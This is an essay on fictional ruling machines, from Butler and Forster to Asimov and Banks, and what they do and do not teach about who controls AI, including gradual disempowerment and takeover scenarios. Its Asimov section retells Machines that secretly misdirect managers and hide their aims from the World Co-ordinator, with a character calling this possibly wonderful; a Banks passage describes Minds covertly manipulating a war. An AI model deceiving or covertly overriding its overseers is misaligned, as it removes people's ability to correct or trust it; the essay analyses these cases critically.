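# The ruling machine in fiction and its limits as a guide to governing AI

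## The ruling machine in fiction and the question of who controls AI

A ruling machine is a fictional machine, or a linked set of machines, that holds final power over a society. It may rule by force, by appointment, or because people have come to depend on it. Writers have imagined such machines since the nineteenth century. Two of the best known are the Machine that feeds and houses humanity in E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909) and Skynet, the military computer of the *Terminator* films. The aggressive version is largely Western. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasts the Terminator with Japanese fiction, where intelligent machines appear more often as friends or tools, like the robot cat Doraemon.

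These stories reach people who make decisions about real artificial intelligence (AI). The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, which grew out of four workshops with more than 150 specialists, says that policymakers either respond to the prevalent stories because the public does or absorb them directly. An analysis of over 100,000 film subtitles presented there found that control, or the loss of it, recurred in films about AI. But "control" can mean several different things, and stories about a ruling machine make them hard to tell apart.

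### Four questions about control

In its plainest form the picture is this. There is one machine. It runs everything that counts, nobody can overrule it or switch it off, and once it has power people do not get that power back. Anyone who accepts the whole picture has answered four separate questions at once:

- How many AI systems are there?
- How many people or bodies control them?
- Can people overrule or stop them?
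- If power passes to a machine, or to whoever runs it, can people take it back?

Counting AI systems takes some care because software is easy to copy. A modern AI system is built around a model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that are fixed by training. A company can run one model in a million conversations at once. Whether that counts as one system or a million depends on the concern, because the copies share the same flaws but don't necessarily share information or a plan.

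The number of controllers is a fact about people and institutions. Under centralised control, one body, or a few acting together, decides what advanced AI systems may do. Under distributed control, many separate bodies hold that power and can check or outlast one another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level a "singleton", and that agency could be a human government or a machine. People have also fought over who controls other technologies. The Royal Society recounts that much of the anger in the dispute over genetically modified crops concerned the corporations behind the seeds. Many people now fear that a few companies or nations will control AI in the same way.

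Overruling a system, stopping it and reversing its effects are different acts. A hospital can reject one shift pattern from its scheduling program and leave the program running, but to stop the program it needs another way to fill the shifts. A trading program may lose a firm's money faster than anyone can react, but the firm can still scrap it the next day. A general who seizes a country using obedient machines can switch them all off, but doing so does not restore the country's government. When an AI system or group of systems gains power that people can no longer take back, this is usually called a "takeover".

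Two hypothetical cases show how much the answers can vary. In the first, one firm owns three hundred models. One prices insurance, another screens tax returns, and others plan bus routes. They often disagree because different teams trained them, but the firm's board controls them all and could shut them down this afternoon. Whether the public could take back the board's power depends on matters that engineers don't decide, such as whether the tax office still employs people who can read a return.

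Suppose a laboratory releases one open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, and nine thousand clinics, shops and hobbyists run copies. Each controls its own copy and can stop it, but nobody, including the laboratory, can stop them all. The release is irreversible even though nobody has taken power over anyone else.

Neither case requires an especially clever machine. Even a stupid one could hold final power if a constitution gave it that power. Many fictional rulers are superintelligences, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, and real arguments about control tend to concern frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time. Greater ability makes the consequences larger, but it does not determine any of the four answers.

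### From Butler to Turing

The idea is older than the computer. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius" and written by Samuel Butler, later a novelist. The letter applied Darwin's theory, published less than four years earlier, to machinery. Butler argued that machines descend from the lever as animals descend from simpler animals, and that people, by choosing which machines to keep and improve, do for them what natural selection does for living things. On this view, people are breeding their own successors. Butler expected humans to become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and probably to live better than before, since the machines would need them for repairs and reproduction.

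Nobody in Butler's future rules by giving orders. The machines are a race with no chief and no plan, and they gain the upper hand because people and machines come to need each other. Butler asks readers to imagine every animal in Great Britain dead and all foreign trade cut off. People would die in fearful numbers, and machines without people would fare as badly or worse. The letter ends by calling for every machine to be destroyed at once, and adds that readers who reply that this is impossible have conceded that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest". Butler was at least partly joking, but his argument about stopping and reversal is a good one. People still rule if they could do without the machines, and they could lose that ability without noticing.

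In the preface to a later edition of *Erewhon*, Butler recalled that the letter was the first part of the novel he wrote. In the finished book, which he published anonymously in 1872, a traveller finds a country whose people once rose up and destroyed most of their mechanical inventions, and he translates the treatise that explains why. The Erewhonians did reverse the transfer of power to machines, but they gave up most of their technology to do it.

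Alan Turing, the mathematician and computing pioneer, took up the novel's idea in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. Turing argued that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so people should at some stage expect them "to take control" in the way that *Erewhon* mentions. *Irony with a Point*, a study of what Turing meant by such remarks, notes that the talk was aimed at intellectuals who feared for their jobs. It also argues that Turing hoped machines that learned from their own experience would help to distribute power.

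Later writers have dropped the irony. New Frame's *Covid-19 and the rise of AI* (2020) reports the remark as a straightforward prediction. It also adds a "gorilla problem", about apes overtaken by their human relatives, which is not in the lecture. Even as a prediction, the remark lacks detail. Turing speaks of machines in the plural and does not say who would own them or whether anyone could stop them.

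### Dubarle's governing machine and Wiener's answer

A far more detailed version had already appeared in France. Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar with a strong interest in logic, reviewed *Cybernetics*, by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948, about two months after it came out. The book had named the general science of control and communication in animals and machines. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, points out that hardly any machines worth calling computers existed then, and none in France. Dubarle (1948), in *Une nouvelle science, la cybernétique*, still turned to politics and asked whether the new techniques might lead to a *machine à gouverner*, a machine for governing.

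Dubarle based his case on devices that existed or that engineers could already imagine. Anti-aircraft predictors estimated where a pilot under fire would fly next, so a machine could forecast human behaviour if it worked with probabilities. A chess-playing machine would show that a machine could also choose a good move. Government, he argued, resembles a game in the mathematician John von Neumann's sense, a contest in which each player's best choice depends on what the others do, though politics has many players and incomplete rules. A governing machine would gather figures on production and markets, combine them with the average psychology of the population, and work out the likely result of each available policy. The state that owned it would become the shrewdest player in every field and the only coordinator of all the partial decisions. It would not need violence, because anyone who played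 against it would have to choose between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan.

Dubarle also saw that a ruling machine would struggle to predict human beings, because they change the rules as they play, partly in reaction to the last result. The Gallup poll had just failed to predict President Truman's re-election. Forecasts would be stable only if the mass of players stayed unaware while skilled players exploited them, or if the players had enough goodwill to leave decisions to one or a few leaders with arbitrary privileges. Dubarle therefore warned of a world state that would make Hobbes's Leviathan, the all-powerful sovereign of seventeenth-century political theory, seem like a pleasant joke.

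The review leaves open how many states would control the machine. It might serve many states that divide the earth between them, or "un gouvernement unique", a single government for the planet. The English version that Wiener later printed has "a human government" here, which loses the important word "single". In either case, the danger lies in what the machine does for the state that holds it.

Wiener (1950) took up that point in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. The revised edition of 1954 quotes the review at length, then dismisses the fear most readers would have taken from it, that the governing machine would win control of humanity for itself. Wiener considered the machine "far too crude and imperfect" for that. He thought the real danger was that "a human being or a block of human beings" would use such machines to tighten their hold on everyone else, or that leaders would adopt political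 techniques as narrow as if a machine had devised them. He believed this had begun, because both sides in the Cold War were applying game theory to strategy. Each therefore already had a governing machine of a sort, made up of a method and the officials who applied it mechanically. Armies and corporations could be machines in the same sense, with people for cogs.

Wiener credited Butler with an early form of the warning, because the machines in *Erewhon* cannot act for themselves and conquer by using people as their organs. In a passage that Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* reprints, Wiener calls the dominance that Butler imagined "a most immediate and non-metaphorical problem". He was referring to the labour market, where anyone who competes with mechanical slaves must accept the conditions of slave labour.

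Wiener's claim that the machine was too crude depended on the machines of his time, and he hedged it even then, saying that this weakness "saves us so far". It is much less convincing now. His claim about owners has held up better, because a more capable machine also makes its owner more powerful, up to the point where the owner can no longer direct it.

Wiener also worried about this. A decision-making machine that cannot learn will follow its instructions literally, like the monkey's paw in W. W. Jacobs's story, which grants a father's wish for money in the form of compensation for his son's death. A machine that can learn may not decide as its users would have. This problem is now called alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. Solving it would still leave open who those makers and users are, so a perfectly aligned machine could serve a dictator.

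### Four uses of a story in policy

By September 1950, Triclot recounts, Dubarle saw less urgency. He wrote in the review *Esprit* that the means for scientific government had barely begun to exist and that there was time to think about it. Whether his 1948 article was therefore a mistake depends on its purpose, and people use stories about machines in policy in at least four ways.

Any single forecast is likely to be wrong, so it helps to have several. The Royal Society concluded from the history of nuclear power that public debate needs a range of credible scenarios that the main parties agree on. The governing machine was a poor forecast of the next few years, but Dubarle had said in his review that it would not arrive very soon.

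It is hard to tell whether a warning worked, because the events it described might not have happened anyway. Some participants in the nuclear workshop thought that fear had done some good by pushing engineers to build safety into their working culture. In 2020, a New Frame column used Forster's story to warn against the facial recognition and tracing apps that governments had adopted during the pandemic. But the danger it described was "evil governments run by craven men", which matches Wiener's concern about people using machines to control others more than Forster's story of a machine that rules.

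A story used as a thought experiment sets some conditions and describes what would follow from them, whether or not they are likely. The reader's job is to check the reasoning. Butler's Britain without animals is one example. Dubarle's two conditions for a stable forecast are another, and they are interesting even if nobody ever builds the machine. Triclot argues that the fiction also helped its first readers understand what the new machines were, by showing the machines in full operation before they existed.

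Fiction's remaining use is as shared vocabulary, because a name from a story lets people refer to an idea quickly. The Royal Society found that many British news outlets use the Terminator when they cover AI safety, partly because journalists under time pressure need an image that readers will recognise. But the name also reminds readers of the rest of the film, including the metal skeleton and the hatred of humanity.

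A story can do any of these jobs well even if every detail is false, so falsehood is a poor test of whether it misleads. For policy, a story is misleading when it hides options people have or presents options they don't have. A film in which the heroes win by blowing up a single computer presents an option that would be useless against a model running on nine thousand machines. The same film leaves out less dramatic options, such as a second regulator with the power to check the first, or a contract that requires a hospital to keep staff who can work without the software. Stories lean this way because conflict holds an audience and a society in which nothing goes wrong makes a dull plot. This may be related to what the researchers Vicsek and Pinter call the imagination gap, people's ability to picture bad AI futures in more detail than good ones.

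Mistakes of this kind do harm when officials act on them. The Royal Society argued that false hopes can lead governments to leave an industry alone when it needs rules, and that false fears can lead them to smother it or spend years regulating something that never needed it. But which hopes and fears are false changes with the technology, so anyone who calls a story misleading has to say for what year. In the same report, the Society complained that many stories about AI dwelt on things "decades if not centuries" away, an estimate that already looks far too long given the systems of 2026.

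## Dependence without a ruler in Forster's "The Machine Stops"

*The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909) is the best-known story about a machine that rules because people depend on it. Almost everyone lives alone underground, in a room that a worldwide Machine supplies with air, light, food and conversation. Vashti, who lectures on the history of music, reluctantly crosses the world to visit her son Kuno, who has climbed to the surface without permission. Some years later the Machine breaks down and both of them die. The story contains plenty of coercion, but no one in it, human or mechanical, is clearly in charge.

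### How the underground society runs

Vashti's room is hexagonal and holds an armchair and a reading desk. Buttons bring her food, clothing, music and a hot bath. She knows several thousand people and talks to them through speaking-tubes and a glowing blue plate, but she goes months without meeting anyone face to face. Every room on earth is the same. Vashti finds her bed too large but doesn't complain, because beds come in one size and a second size would require vast alterations to the Machine.

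Vashti has one book, the Book of the Machine, which lists the button to press in any situation. One of its rules is that parents' duties end at the moment of birth. The Book is published by a Central Committee, the nearest thing the world has to a government. In its early days the Committee banned attempts to fly westwards fast enough to keep pace with the sun. More recently it has refused to let Kuno become a father because he is muscular, and this society treats strength as a defect. Every infant is examined, and those who look likely to grow up strong are destroyed, though the text never makes clear whether a person or a machine does this.

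The Mending Apparatus, a set of long white tubes that Kuno compares to worms, makes repairs. When he breaks out through an old ventilation shaft, the tubes close the gap behind him. They then come up the shaft, strip the hollow where he is hiding of brushwood, fern and everything else loose, and drag it all down along with him. By his account, one of them kills a woman who came to help him.

The punishment for serious disobedience is Homelessness, or expulsion to the surface, where the air kills people raised underground. The bones of those who died there after a Great Rebellion lie around the exits, and Vashti mentions them as a lesson that everybody knows. Hardly anyone in her time needs it, because few want to leave.

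### From bad music to no air

In the years after Kuno's escape, the Central Committee abolishes respirators, which people need to visit the surface. A few lecturers protest that they can no longer study their subjects, but then find that a lecture on the sea is received just as well when they compile it from earlier lectures. Around the same time, people begin to worship the Machine openly. Neither change does immediate damage, but the loss of respirators removes the only legal way to reach the surface, and the new religion makes it impious to think that the Machine could fail.

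Knowledge of how the Machine works has long been shrinking. The original designers left full directions, but each of their successors learned only a portion. As people came to know their own duties better, they understood less of their neighbours', until "there was not one who understood the monster as a whole".

The trouble begins when Vashti hears gasping sighs in her favourite symphonies and complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises to put things right shortly. When she threatens to go to the Central Committee, she learns that it accepts personal complaints only through the same committee that has failed to make the repair. She asks whether other people have complained, and the committee refuses to answer because the question is "unmechanical". A friend has also complained, about a jarring noise that might be in the wall or in the friend's own head, but neither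 of them can tell whether these are private annoyances or signs of a general failure.

Then people get used to the Machine's faults. Vashti comes to hear the sighs in the music as part of the melody. The fruit goes mouldy, the bath water stinks and the poetry machine produces bad rhymes, and each defect is "bitterly complained of at first, and then acquiesced in and forgotten".

One day the beds fail to appear anywhere in the world. Nobody can get used to going without sleep, so this time people are angry, but they blame a saboteur who wants to make himself king and call for his death. The committee calms them by confessing that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. This should alarm them, because once repairs stop, faults pile up even if the rest of the Machine breaks no more often than before. Instead, the public takes the confession as a reason for patience. A famous lecturer tells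 his audience that the Apparatus has treated them well in the past and that they should do without their beds until it recovers.

After that the light dims and the air turns foul. People talk of a "provisional dictatorship", and the people of Sumatra are asked to familiarise themselves with the central power station, which is in France. Most people pray. Then the communication system fails everywhere at once, without warning, and the silence kills thousands who have never lived without the Machine's hum. Crowds in the tunnels fight over electric bells that no longer summon trains. Vashti finds Kuno among the dying just before an air-ship crashes through the city and kills them both.

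### Whether the Machine wants anything

Kuno believes that the Machine has escaped its makers. "We cannot make it do our will now," he tells his mother, adding that it would let people die if it could work without them. He is the story's rebel, and readers naturally take his side. The narrator also writes at times as though the Machine had a will, saying that it "refused" Vashti's requests for euthanasia and did not desire to hand on a type like Kuno's. These passages, together with the worms, can make the story look like an early one about a rogue AI, a system that pursues its own aims against the people who made it.

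The text gives little support to reading the Machine as a ruler with aims of its own. The committee refuses Kuno's request to become a father. The worms collect ferns as readily as they collect Kuno, as a repair device might if its rule for clearing obstructions were too broad. The Machine never speaks or bargains, and it does nothing effective to save itself. Many of the remarks about its wishes come from people who worship it, including the lecturer who feels sure that patience "would be the wish of the Machine". The woman's death is the hardest detail to explain, since clearing obstructions would not normally involve piercing someone's throat. But only Kuno saw it, and a mechanism can kill someone without having aims.

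The narrator blames neither the Machine nor the Central Committee for the end of respirators and the return of religion. The committee announced these changes but no more caused them than kings caused wars. It yielded to "some invincible pressure, which came no one knew whither". The committee nominally controls the Machine but does not really decide anything. People cannot switch the Machine off because it makes their air, and they cannot recover power from it either, at least underground. Kuno says before he dies that he has met people living on the surface, hidden in the mist and the ferns. If he is right, humanity regains its independence, but nearly everyone who had lost it dies.

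### A reply to Wells and a late reputation

In a later introduction to his collected stories, Forster called "The Machine Stops" a reaction to one of the earlier heavens of the novelist H. G. Wells. A likely target is *A Modern Utopia* (1905), in which a dedicated order of administrators, the samurai, runs a prosperous world state for everybody's benefit. March-Russel, in *When the Machine Stops*, also describes Forster's underground society as a world state and reads the story as a fable of technological alienation. Forster kept the comfort and single government of Wells's utopia but removed the competent administrators.

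Critics were slow to admire the story. Alastair Benn collects their verdicts in Engelsberg Ideas' *Great Books*. In 1962, K. W. Gransden found it the longest and most tedious of Forster's stories, and in 1965 Alan Wilde thought it too schematic and too didactic. Opinion changed when daily life began to resemble the setting. In May 2020, near the end of Britain's first pandemic lockdown, the BBC's Will Gompertz called it an astonishingly accurate description of life that year. Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet, said the story sounded like everybody on Zoom.

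That praise is for the rooms and the screens, which Forster foresaw remarkably well. The writer Paul Kingsnorth, whom Benn also cites, came closer to the plot when he called the interconnected global economy "the Machine" and saw its blocked supply chains as a first sign that it might be faltering.

### Lepore, Chiang and the missing owners

In 2026 the historian Jill Lepore made the story part of an argument about corporate power. Her book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* traces a fantasy, dating back to the 1860s, of machines replacing human judgment. She explained the title in the Scientific American interview *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*. In an artificial state, machines govern people without their consent, and the machines belong to corporations owned by people nobody elected. Lepore objects to a change that came around the start of the twenty-first century,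 when Silicon Valley's libertarianism shaped the internet and then spread to social media and AI. She does not object to government machinery as such, which American officials have used to count the census since the late nineteenth century.

Lepore calls "The Machine Stops" her favourite of the stories she found, and "terrifyingly prescient", but ownership hardly comes up in it. Vashti's little room belongs to her, the missing beds have "owners", and Kuno remarks in passing that a man's hands are the measure for ownership, but nobody owns the Machine. The story has no companies, wages or prices, and the members of the Central Committee never appear, so none is shown getting rich. Forster's people also differ from Lepore's citizens, who never agreed to the artificial state. They applaud each new dependence, though the bones of people expelled to the surface remain in sight.

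Lepore has therefore added owners, which the story lacks. This is a fair use of a fable, but it changes which remedies could work. A court or an electorate can act against an owner, but if nobody owns the machine, the society that depends on it has to work out who could repair or replace it.

Lepore's view of corporations draws on the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang. In the usual robot-apocalypse story, people give a machine a goal and it pursues that goal without limit. In Nick Bostrom's well-known thought experiment, a robot told to make paper clips as efficiently as possible kills everyone because people get in the way. As Lepore retells the argument, Chiang says the modern corporation already behaves like this, destroying a wetland or cutting down a forest to reach its goals. On this view, there is no particular reason to expect real robots to act the same way, except that the people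 programming them run corporations that do.

That exception is large because corporations build nearly all frontier models. If Chiang is right about corporations, the argument gives people more reason to worry about AI. It also cannot be used to predict how any particular system will behave. People may have learned to fear relentless machines by watching relentless companies, but the machines could still turn out to be relentless. Wiener had already counted corporations as machines in 1950, and he took the comparison as a warning about both.

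The comparison to a paper-clip factory works less well as a reading of Forster, because his Machine doesn't maximise anything. It is more like a neglected public utility. Its air-ships cross the world empty because keeping the service going is easier than stopping it.

Lepore also sees signs that the artificial state is starting to fall. American voters of both parties have been recalling officials who approved large data centres for AI, and she points out that in the stories natural limits always stop the machine from growing. Forster does accuse humanity of exploiting nature too far in one sentence of "The Machine Stops". But the Machine doesn't visibly run short of anything, and in the plot it breaks down because maintenance fails.

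### Gradual disempowerment

The idea in current AI research that comes closest to the plot is "gradual disempowerment". Jan Kulveit and colleagues set it out in January 2025 in a paper of that name, as an alternative to the usual picture of a sudden takeover. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and governments have served people tolerably well in part because they need people to work, buy things, pass on ideas and pay taxes.
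2. AI systems become better or cheaper than people at more and more of this, and competition pushes firms and governments to use them.
3. An institution that no longer needs people has less reason to look after them.
4. Losses in one area cause losses in others. People who no longer matter to the economy have less influence on the state, and a state with powerful AI can shape what they think about it.
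5. In the end people cannot get their influence back, even though no AI system ever set out to seize power.

The conference version of the paper, *Position*, gives the example of a state funded by taxes on AI profits, which would have little incentive to keep its citizens represented. The researchers also say that nobody has a plausible plan for preventing all this, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

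Forster's society changes in a similar way, by small steps that nearly everybody welcomes, and its committees keep their formal powers to the end. But the Machine needs people, as Butler's machines did. Kuno describes them as blood corpuscles in its arteries, and it fails when they become too ignorant to serve it. Kulveit and colleagues worry instead about machines that run perfectly well without people, and a society in that position could not count on a breakdown to set anyone free.

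*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves the term "permanent disempowerment" for cases in which people have lost their influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic means of restoring it, so dependence alone doesn't qualify. Forster's underground population probably meets that definition sometime between the loss of the last designers and the abolition of respirators. Humanity as a whole doesn't meet it if Kuno is right that people live on the surface.

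Some critics doubt that the process would disempower everybody. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, accepts that people might stop earning wages but argues that some would still own the capital and that governments could tax what AI systems earned. People with money would still choose which culture to pay for. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose power, and would have every reason to act on the answer. On this view, it is more likely that a small human elite gains extreme power or that misaligned AI causes a catastrophe. The notes include a guess that a world in which alignment works and everyone still loses power is about ten times less likely than these outcomes.

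Much depends on whether people who hold formal power keep real power. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends them. An AI system that faithfully served a ministry might likewise leave the minister with little to do except sign documents. English kings, however, noticed when their power was under threat. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed after fights with Parliament, which suggests that powerful people tend to see such changes coming and resist them.

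One reason the Central Committee doesn't resist is that nobody alive understands the Machine well enough to tell the committee it is losing control. AI could help people understand the systems they depend on, for example by explaining an entire power grid to the people who run it, provided that the explanation was true and they wanted to hear it. The second condition may be harder to meet. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* tries to build the best case for the theory it criticises by describing a scenario in which people come to prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down the risks, while a shrinking minority keeps asking for the truth. Forster's lecturer, who tells a sleepless public to be patient, plays down the risks in a similar way.

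Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that scenarios of this kind treat people as onlookers, with each effect reinforcing the next and no one resisting. People have resisted hard in the past. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and on different terms, whereas Kulveit and colleagues foresee a global and permanent loss of power. The machine-breakers mostly lost, and Jedlička grants that their direct effect was often short-lived. Still, the recall votes over data centres are the kind of resistance that the theory has trouble accommodating.

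Forster includes resistance, but the Great Rebellion has already failed when the story begins. He also makes the whole world one society, where even the beds are all one size, so no other country can try something different and show that it works.

### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026 a run of technology failures made the story feel topical again. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, covers trouble at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. Office workers lost their email, bank customers faced delays, and a communications failure grounded aircraft for hours. A man who makes political videos told the reporters that the outages had shown people "how many parts of their lives they've handed over" to systems they don't fully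 understand.

The closest match with the story is that maintenance seems to have caused some of the damage. Several of the problems appeared to come from routine updates or security patches, and Grantham-Philips and colleagues reported that Microsoft partly blamed a failure during a server upgrade. AI plays an indirect part, because AI tools are finding new software flaws, and organisations that hurry to patch them before hackers can use them sometimes break something else.

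The comparison doesn't go much further. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them. These were separate organisations with their own engineers, and the failure of one did not stop the others from making repairs. People also knew about the faults at once, because social media filled with complaints, jokes and conspiracy theories. Vashti, by contrast, hears of another complaint only because a friend happens to mention it, and the committee won't tell her whether there are more.

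In *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, a commentary in Fortune, Goldstein (2026) calls it "the scary part" that the outages were not attacks. This worry has some merit, because years of poor maintenance seldom have a single culprit whom the police can arrest, as they can an attacker. When the beds fail in Forster's story, the crowd underground wants to find a would-be king and kill him, but it loses interest when it learns that the fault is only mechanical.

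### Spare capacity, skills and reform

Vashti's door may be the most useful object in the story for anyone planning for such failures. It still opens when the power goes, because it works on a simple hinge with no connection to the central power station. Hardly anything else underground is independent in this way. The trains and bells fail together, and the Mending Apparatus has broken down long before them, with nothing outside the system to mend it. A hospital that applied this lesson would keep a copy of its patient records that staff could read while the main system was down. It would also make sure that staff could find the fault without using the system that had failed.

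The respirators were spare capacity, and people gave them up because hardly anyone used them. Most spare capacity is rarely used until somebody needs it. People lose skills in much the same way. Nobody asks the people of Sumatra to learn about the power station until the lights are already going out. Staff have to practise working without a system while it still works, when the practice looks like a waste of time and money. How much practice is justified depends on how bad a failure would be. Forster chose the extreme case, a machine that makes the air, where almost any precaution would be justified. A bus company that loses its route planner for a day has a much smaller problem.

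Forster's story also leaves out most of what real societies do about dependence. The Machine has no competitors, so people with stinking bath water can't change supplier. (Rival suppliers help less than they appear to if they all run on the same model or in the same data centre.) There is no regulator either. The committee responsible for repairs also handles complaints about them, whereas an independent office could have counted the complaints and published the total. Nobody can safely pause the Machine, because it supplies the air. In 2026, by contrast, a company can halt one of its own AI models, and governments have some power to make it do so.

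No one in the story attempts reform either. Kuno says that his only remedy is to tell people again and again that he has seen the hills of Wessex. At the end, Vashti expects some fool to start the Machine again and Kuno insists that nobody will, but neither considers a better machine. A better one might have been a machine that the committees kept altering, even for something as minor as giving Vashti a second size of bed to choose from. A few of their engineers would then have needed to know how its parts fitted together, and they might have known what to do when the music went wrong.

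## Machines as planners and ministers in Asimov, Chile and Albania

Forster's Machine fails because nobody knows how to maintain it, but Isaac Asimov imagined machines that work almost perfectly. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the last story in *I, Robot*, four computers run the world economy for everybody's benefit. Two real governments have since appeared to try something similar. In 1971 Chile began Project Cybersyn, a computer network for its nationalised industries, and a British newspaper reported that a computer was running the country. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister announced that a program named Diella would be a minister. Even if these machines serve the public, somebody has to decide what serving the public means, hear complaints about particular decisions, and remove a machine that does the job badly.

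### The mistakes of Asimov's Machines

Asimov's story takes place in 2052, under a world government with four Regions. Each Region has a Machine, a robot brain that works out what people should produce and where. According to a Deseret News (2026) article that retells the story while discussing present-day AI, the Machines have abolished famine and unemployment, among other things. The Machines command no police or soldiers. Managers feed them data and follow their recommendations. Nobody can follow the calculations in detail, because engineers used one brain to design a more complicated one and repeated the step ten times.

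In Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict", Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, notices some small faults. World Steel has produced too much, a canal in Mexico is two months late, the mercury mines at Almaden in Spain are yielding less than they should, and a few thousand workers at food plants in Tientsin have lost their jobs. When Byerley's staff ask a Machine to explain the excess steel, it replies, "The matter admits of no explanation."

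Byerley visits the four people who nominally govern the Regions, and none of them is worried. Ching Hso-lin, in Shanghai, admits his job is mostly a sinecure. Lincoln Ngoma, in the Tropics, thinks his people could manage without their Machine, though more slowly. Madame Szegeczowska, in Geneva, says a Machine can only tell Europe to do what is best for it, and asks what that is. Hiram Mackenzie, in Ottawa, explains that false data cannot mislead a Machine because it rejects any figure that conflicts with the rest of its data.

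Byerley then finds that the people behind several of the failures belong to the Society for Humanity, a group of industrialists and engineers who dislike taking orders from Machines. He concludes that they are trying to discredit the Machines by ignoring their advice. He plans to outlaw the Society and to reserve executive and technical jobs for people who swear they don't belong to it, although he knows this means giving up some civil liberties.

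The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him that he has it backwards. Whenever a manager departs from a Machine's advice, the Machine adds the departure to its data. It can then predict how far that manager will stray next time and adjust its advice so that his disobedience produces the intended result. If nobody can sabotage the Machines, the errors must be deliberate. Asimov's robots obey a First Law against harming a human being or allowing one to come to harm. Calvin argues that the Machines, which work for everyone at once, now apply that law to humanity. Humanity would suffer if people destroyed the Machines, so the Machines are easing their opponents out of positions of influence. They do this gently, so Rama Vrasayana, whose iodine plant fails, gets a lesser job at the plant that beat it. They also keep it secret, because the knowledge would hurt people's pride.

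Byerley finds this horrible, but Calvin thinks it may be wonderful. She argues that people were always at the mercy of economic forces, weather and war, and that the machines now understand those forces and can end the conflicts they cause.

### What Calvin's theory leaves out

Calvin admits that she is guessing. Her argument rests on experts' assurances that a Machine cannot make a mistake or accept false data. Waste in the Eastern Region has risen from about a thousandth of one per cent of turnover to nearly a tenth of one per cent, while the yeast industry that feeds the Region has grown twentyfold. Ching blames the growing complexity. Without the experts' assurances, these figures could mean that planning was becoming too difficult for the Machine.

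Her theory can explain these failures too, and it could explain almost any others. It treats a failure that ruins an opponent as deliberate, and one that ruins nobody in particular might serve a purpose too subtle for people to see, so an official who reasons this way can no longer recognise a fault.

Francisco Villafranca, the engineer on the Mexican canal, shows the harm this can do. After a cave-in, he protested that he had followed the Machine faithfully and that its answer had been different the first time. His superiors put his data through the Machine again, got a new answer and concluded that he had made an error. If Calvin is right, Villafranca was telling the truth, but his superiors checked his claim only with the Machine he was complaining about. A dated copy of the original answer, kept by someone else, would have quickly shown whether the answer had changed.

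The Machines' objective is just as hard to challenge. Engineers wrote a law to protect individuals, and the Machines widened it to cover humanity without asking anyone. Calvin suggests that the best future might be a pastoral society, a rigid caste system or complete anarchy, and that the Machines would take people there without telling them. Byerley holds the highest office in the world, but Calvin predicts that any move he makes against the Machines' plan will constantly run into trouble because they control the economy. They have the power Dubarle feared in his governing machine, but no state holds that power.

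### Four Machines and one ruler

Control is less distributed than four Machines in four Regions might suggest. Each Machine uses the others' results as reliable data, so a fault in one would spread to all of them, as Calvin points out early in the story. They also share a design and, on her theory, a single interpretation of the First Law. Szegeczowska's own Machine advises that Europe remain an economic appendage of the North.

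Extra machines help only if they fail in different ways. Suppose each of four inspectors misses a certain fault one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all four will miss it one time in ten thousand. If they all learned from the same flawed manual, all four may miss it one time in ten, and a manager will still be more confident after seeing four signatures than after seeing one.

Differences in aim matter as well, since four flawless Machines with one purpose would still act as one ruler. A European Machine that promoted Europe's interests could have checked the Northern one. Calvin would not want this, because it might also have revived the rivalries that the Machines exist to prevent, and her peace depends on nobody being in a position to disagree.

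Iain M. Banks was more interested than Asimov in disagreement between machines. In his Culture novels, published between 1987 and 2012, Minds run the starships and vast habitats of a rich, easy-going civilisation. They are artificial intelligences far cleverer than its people. They have different temperaments, gossip about one another and shun those that behave badly. Citizens can move elsewhere, and they vote on large questions such as going to war, but they depend on Minds for nearly everything they know about what other Minds are doing. In *Excession* (1996), a group of Minds secretly manoeuvres a cruel neighbouring species into a war so that the Culture will have grounds to subdue it, and other Minds uncover the plot. The Culture's main check on its rulers is therefore that there are many of them, with different aims. This is more of a check than Asimov's Regions have, but it gives ordinary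 people only a small role.

Hopeful stories of this sort are still in demand. Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* describes a competition in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, invited teams to imagine good futures with AI. In one of those futures, a centralised AI manages the equitable distribution of goods. Its builders would have to decide whether "equitable" meant equal shares, shares according to need or something else, and then find figures that measured it. Engineers in Chile faced similar choices fifty years ago.

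### Stafford Beer's design for Chile

Medina (2011), in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*, treats Cybersyn as the meeting of two utopian projects, a peaceful transition to socialism and a computer system to manage the economy. In July 1971, Medina recounts, the British management theorist Stafford Beer received an unexpected letter from Fernando Flores, a young engineer working for Chile's new socialist president, Salvador Allende. Flores knew Beer's writings on cybernetics and said he was now able to apply such ideas "on a national scale". The government was taking over companies faster than it could find people to run them.

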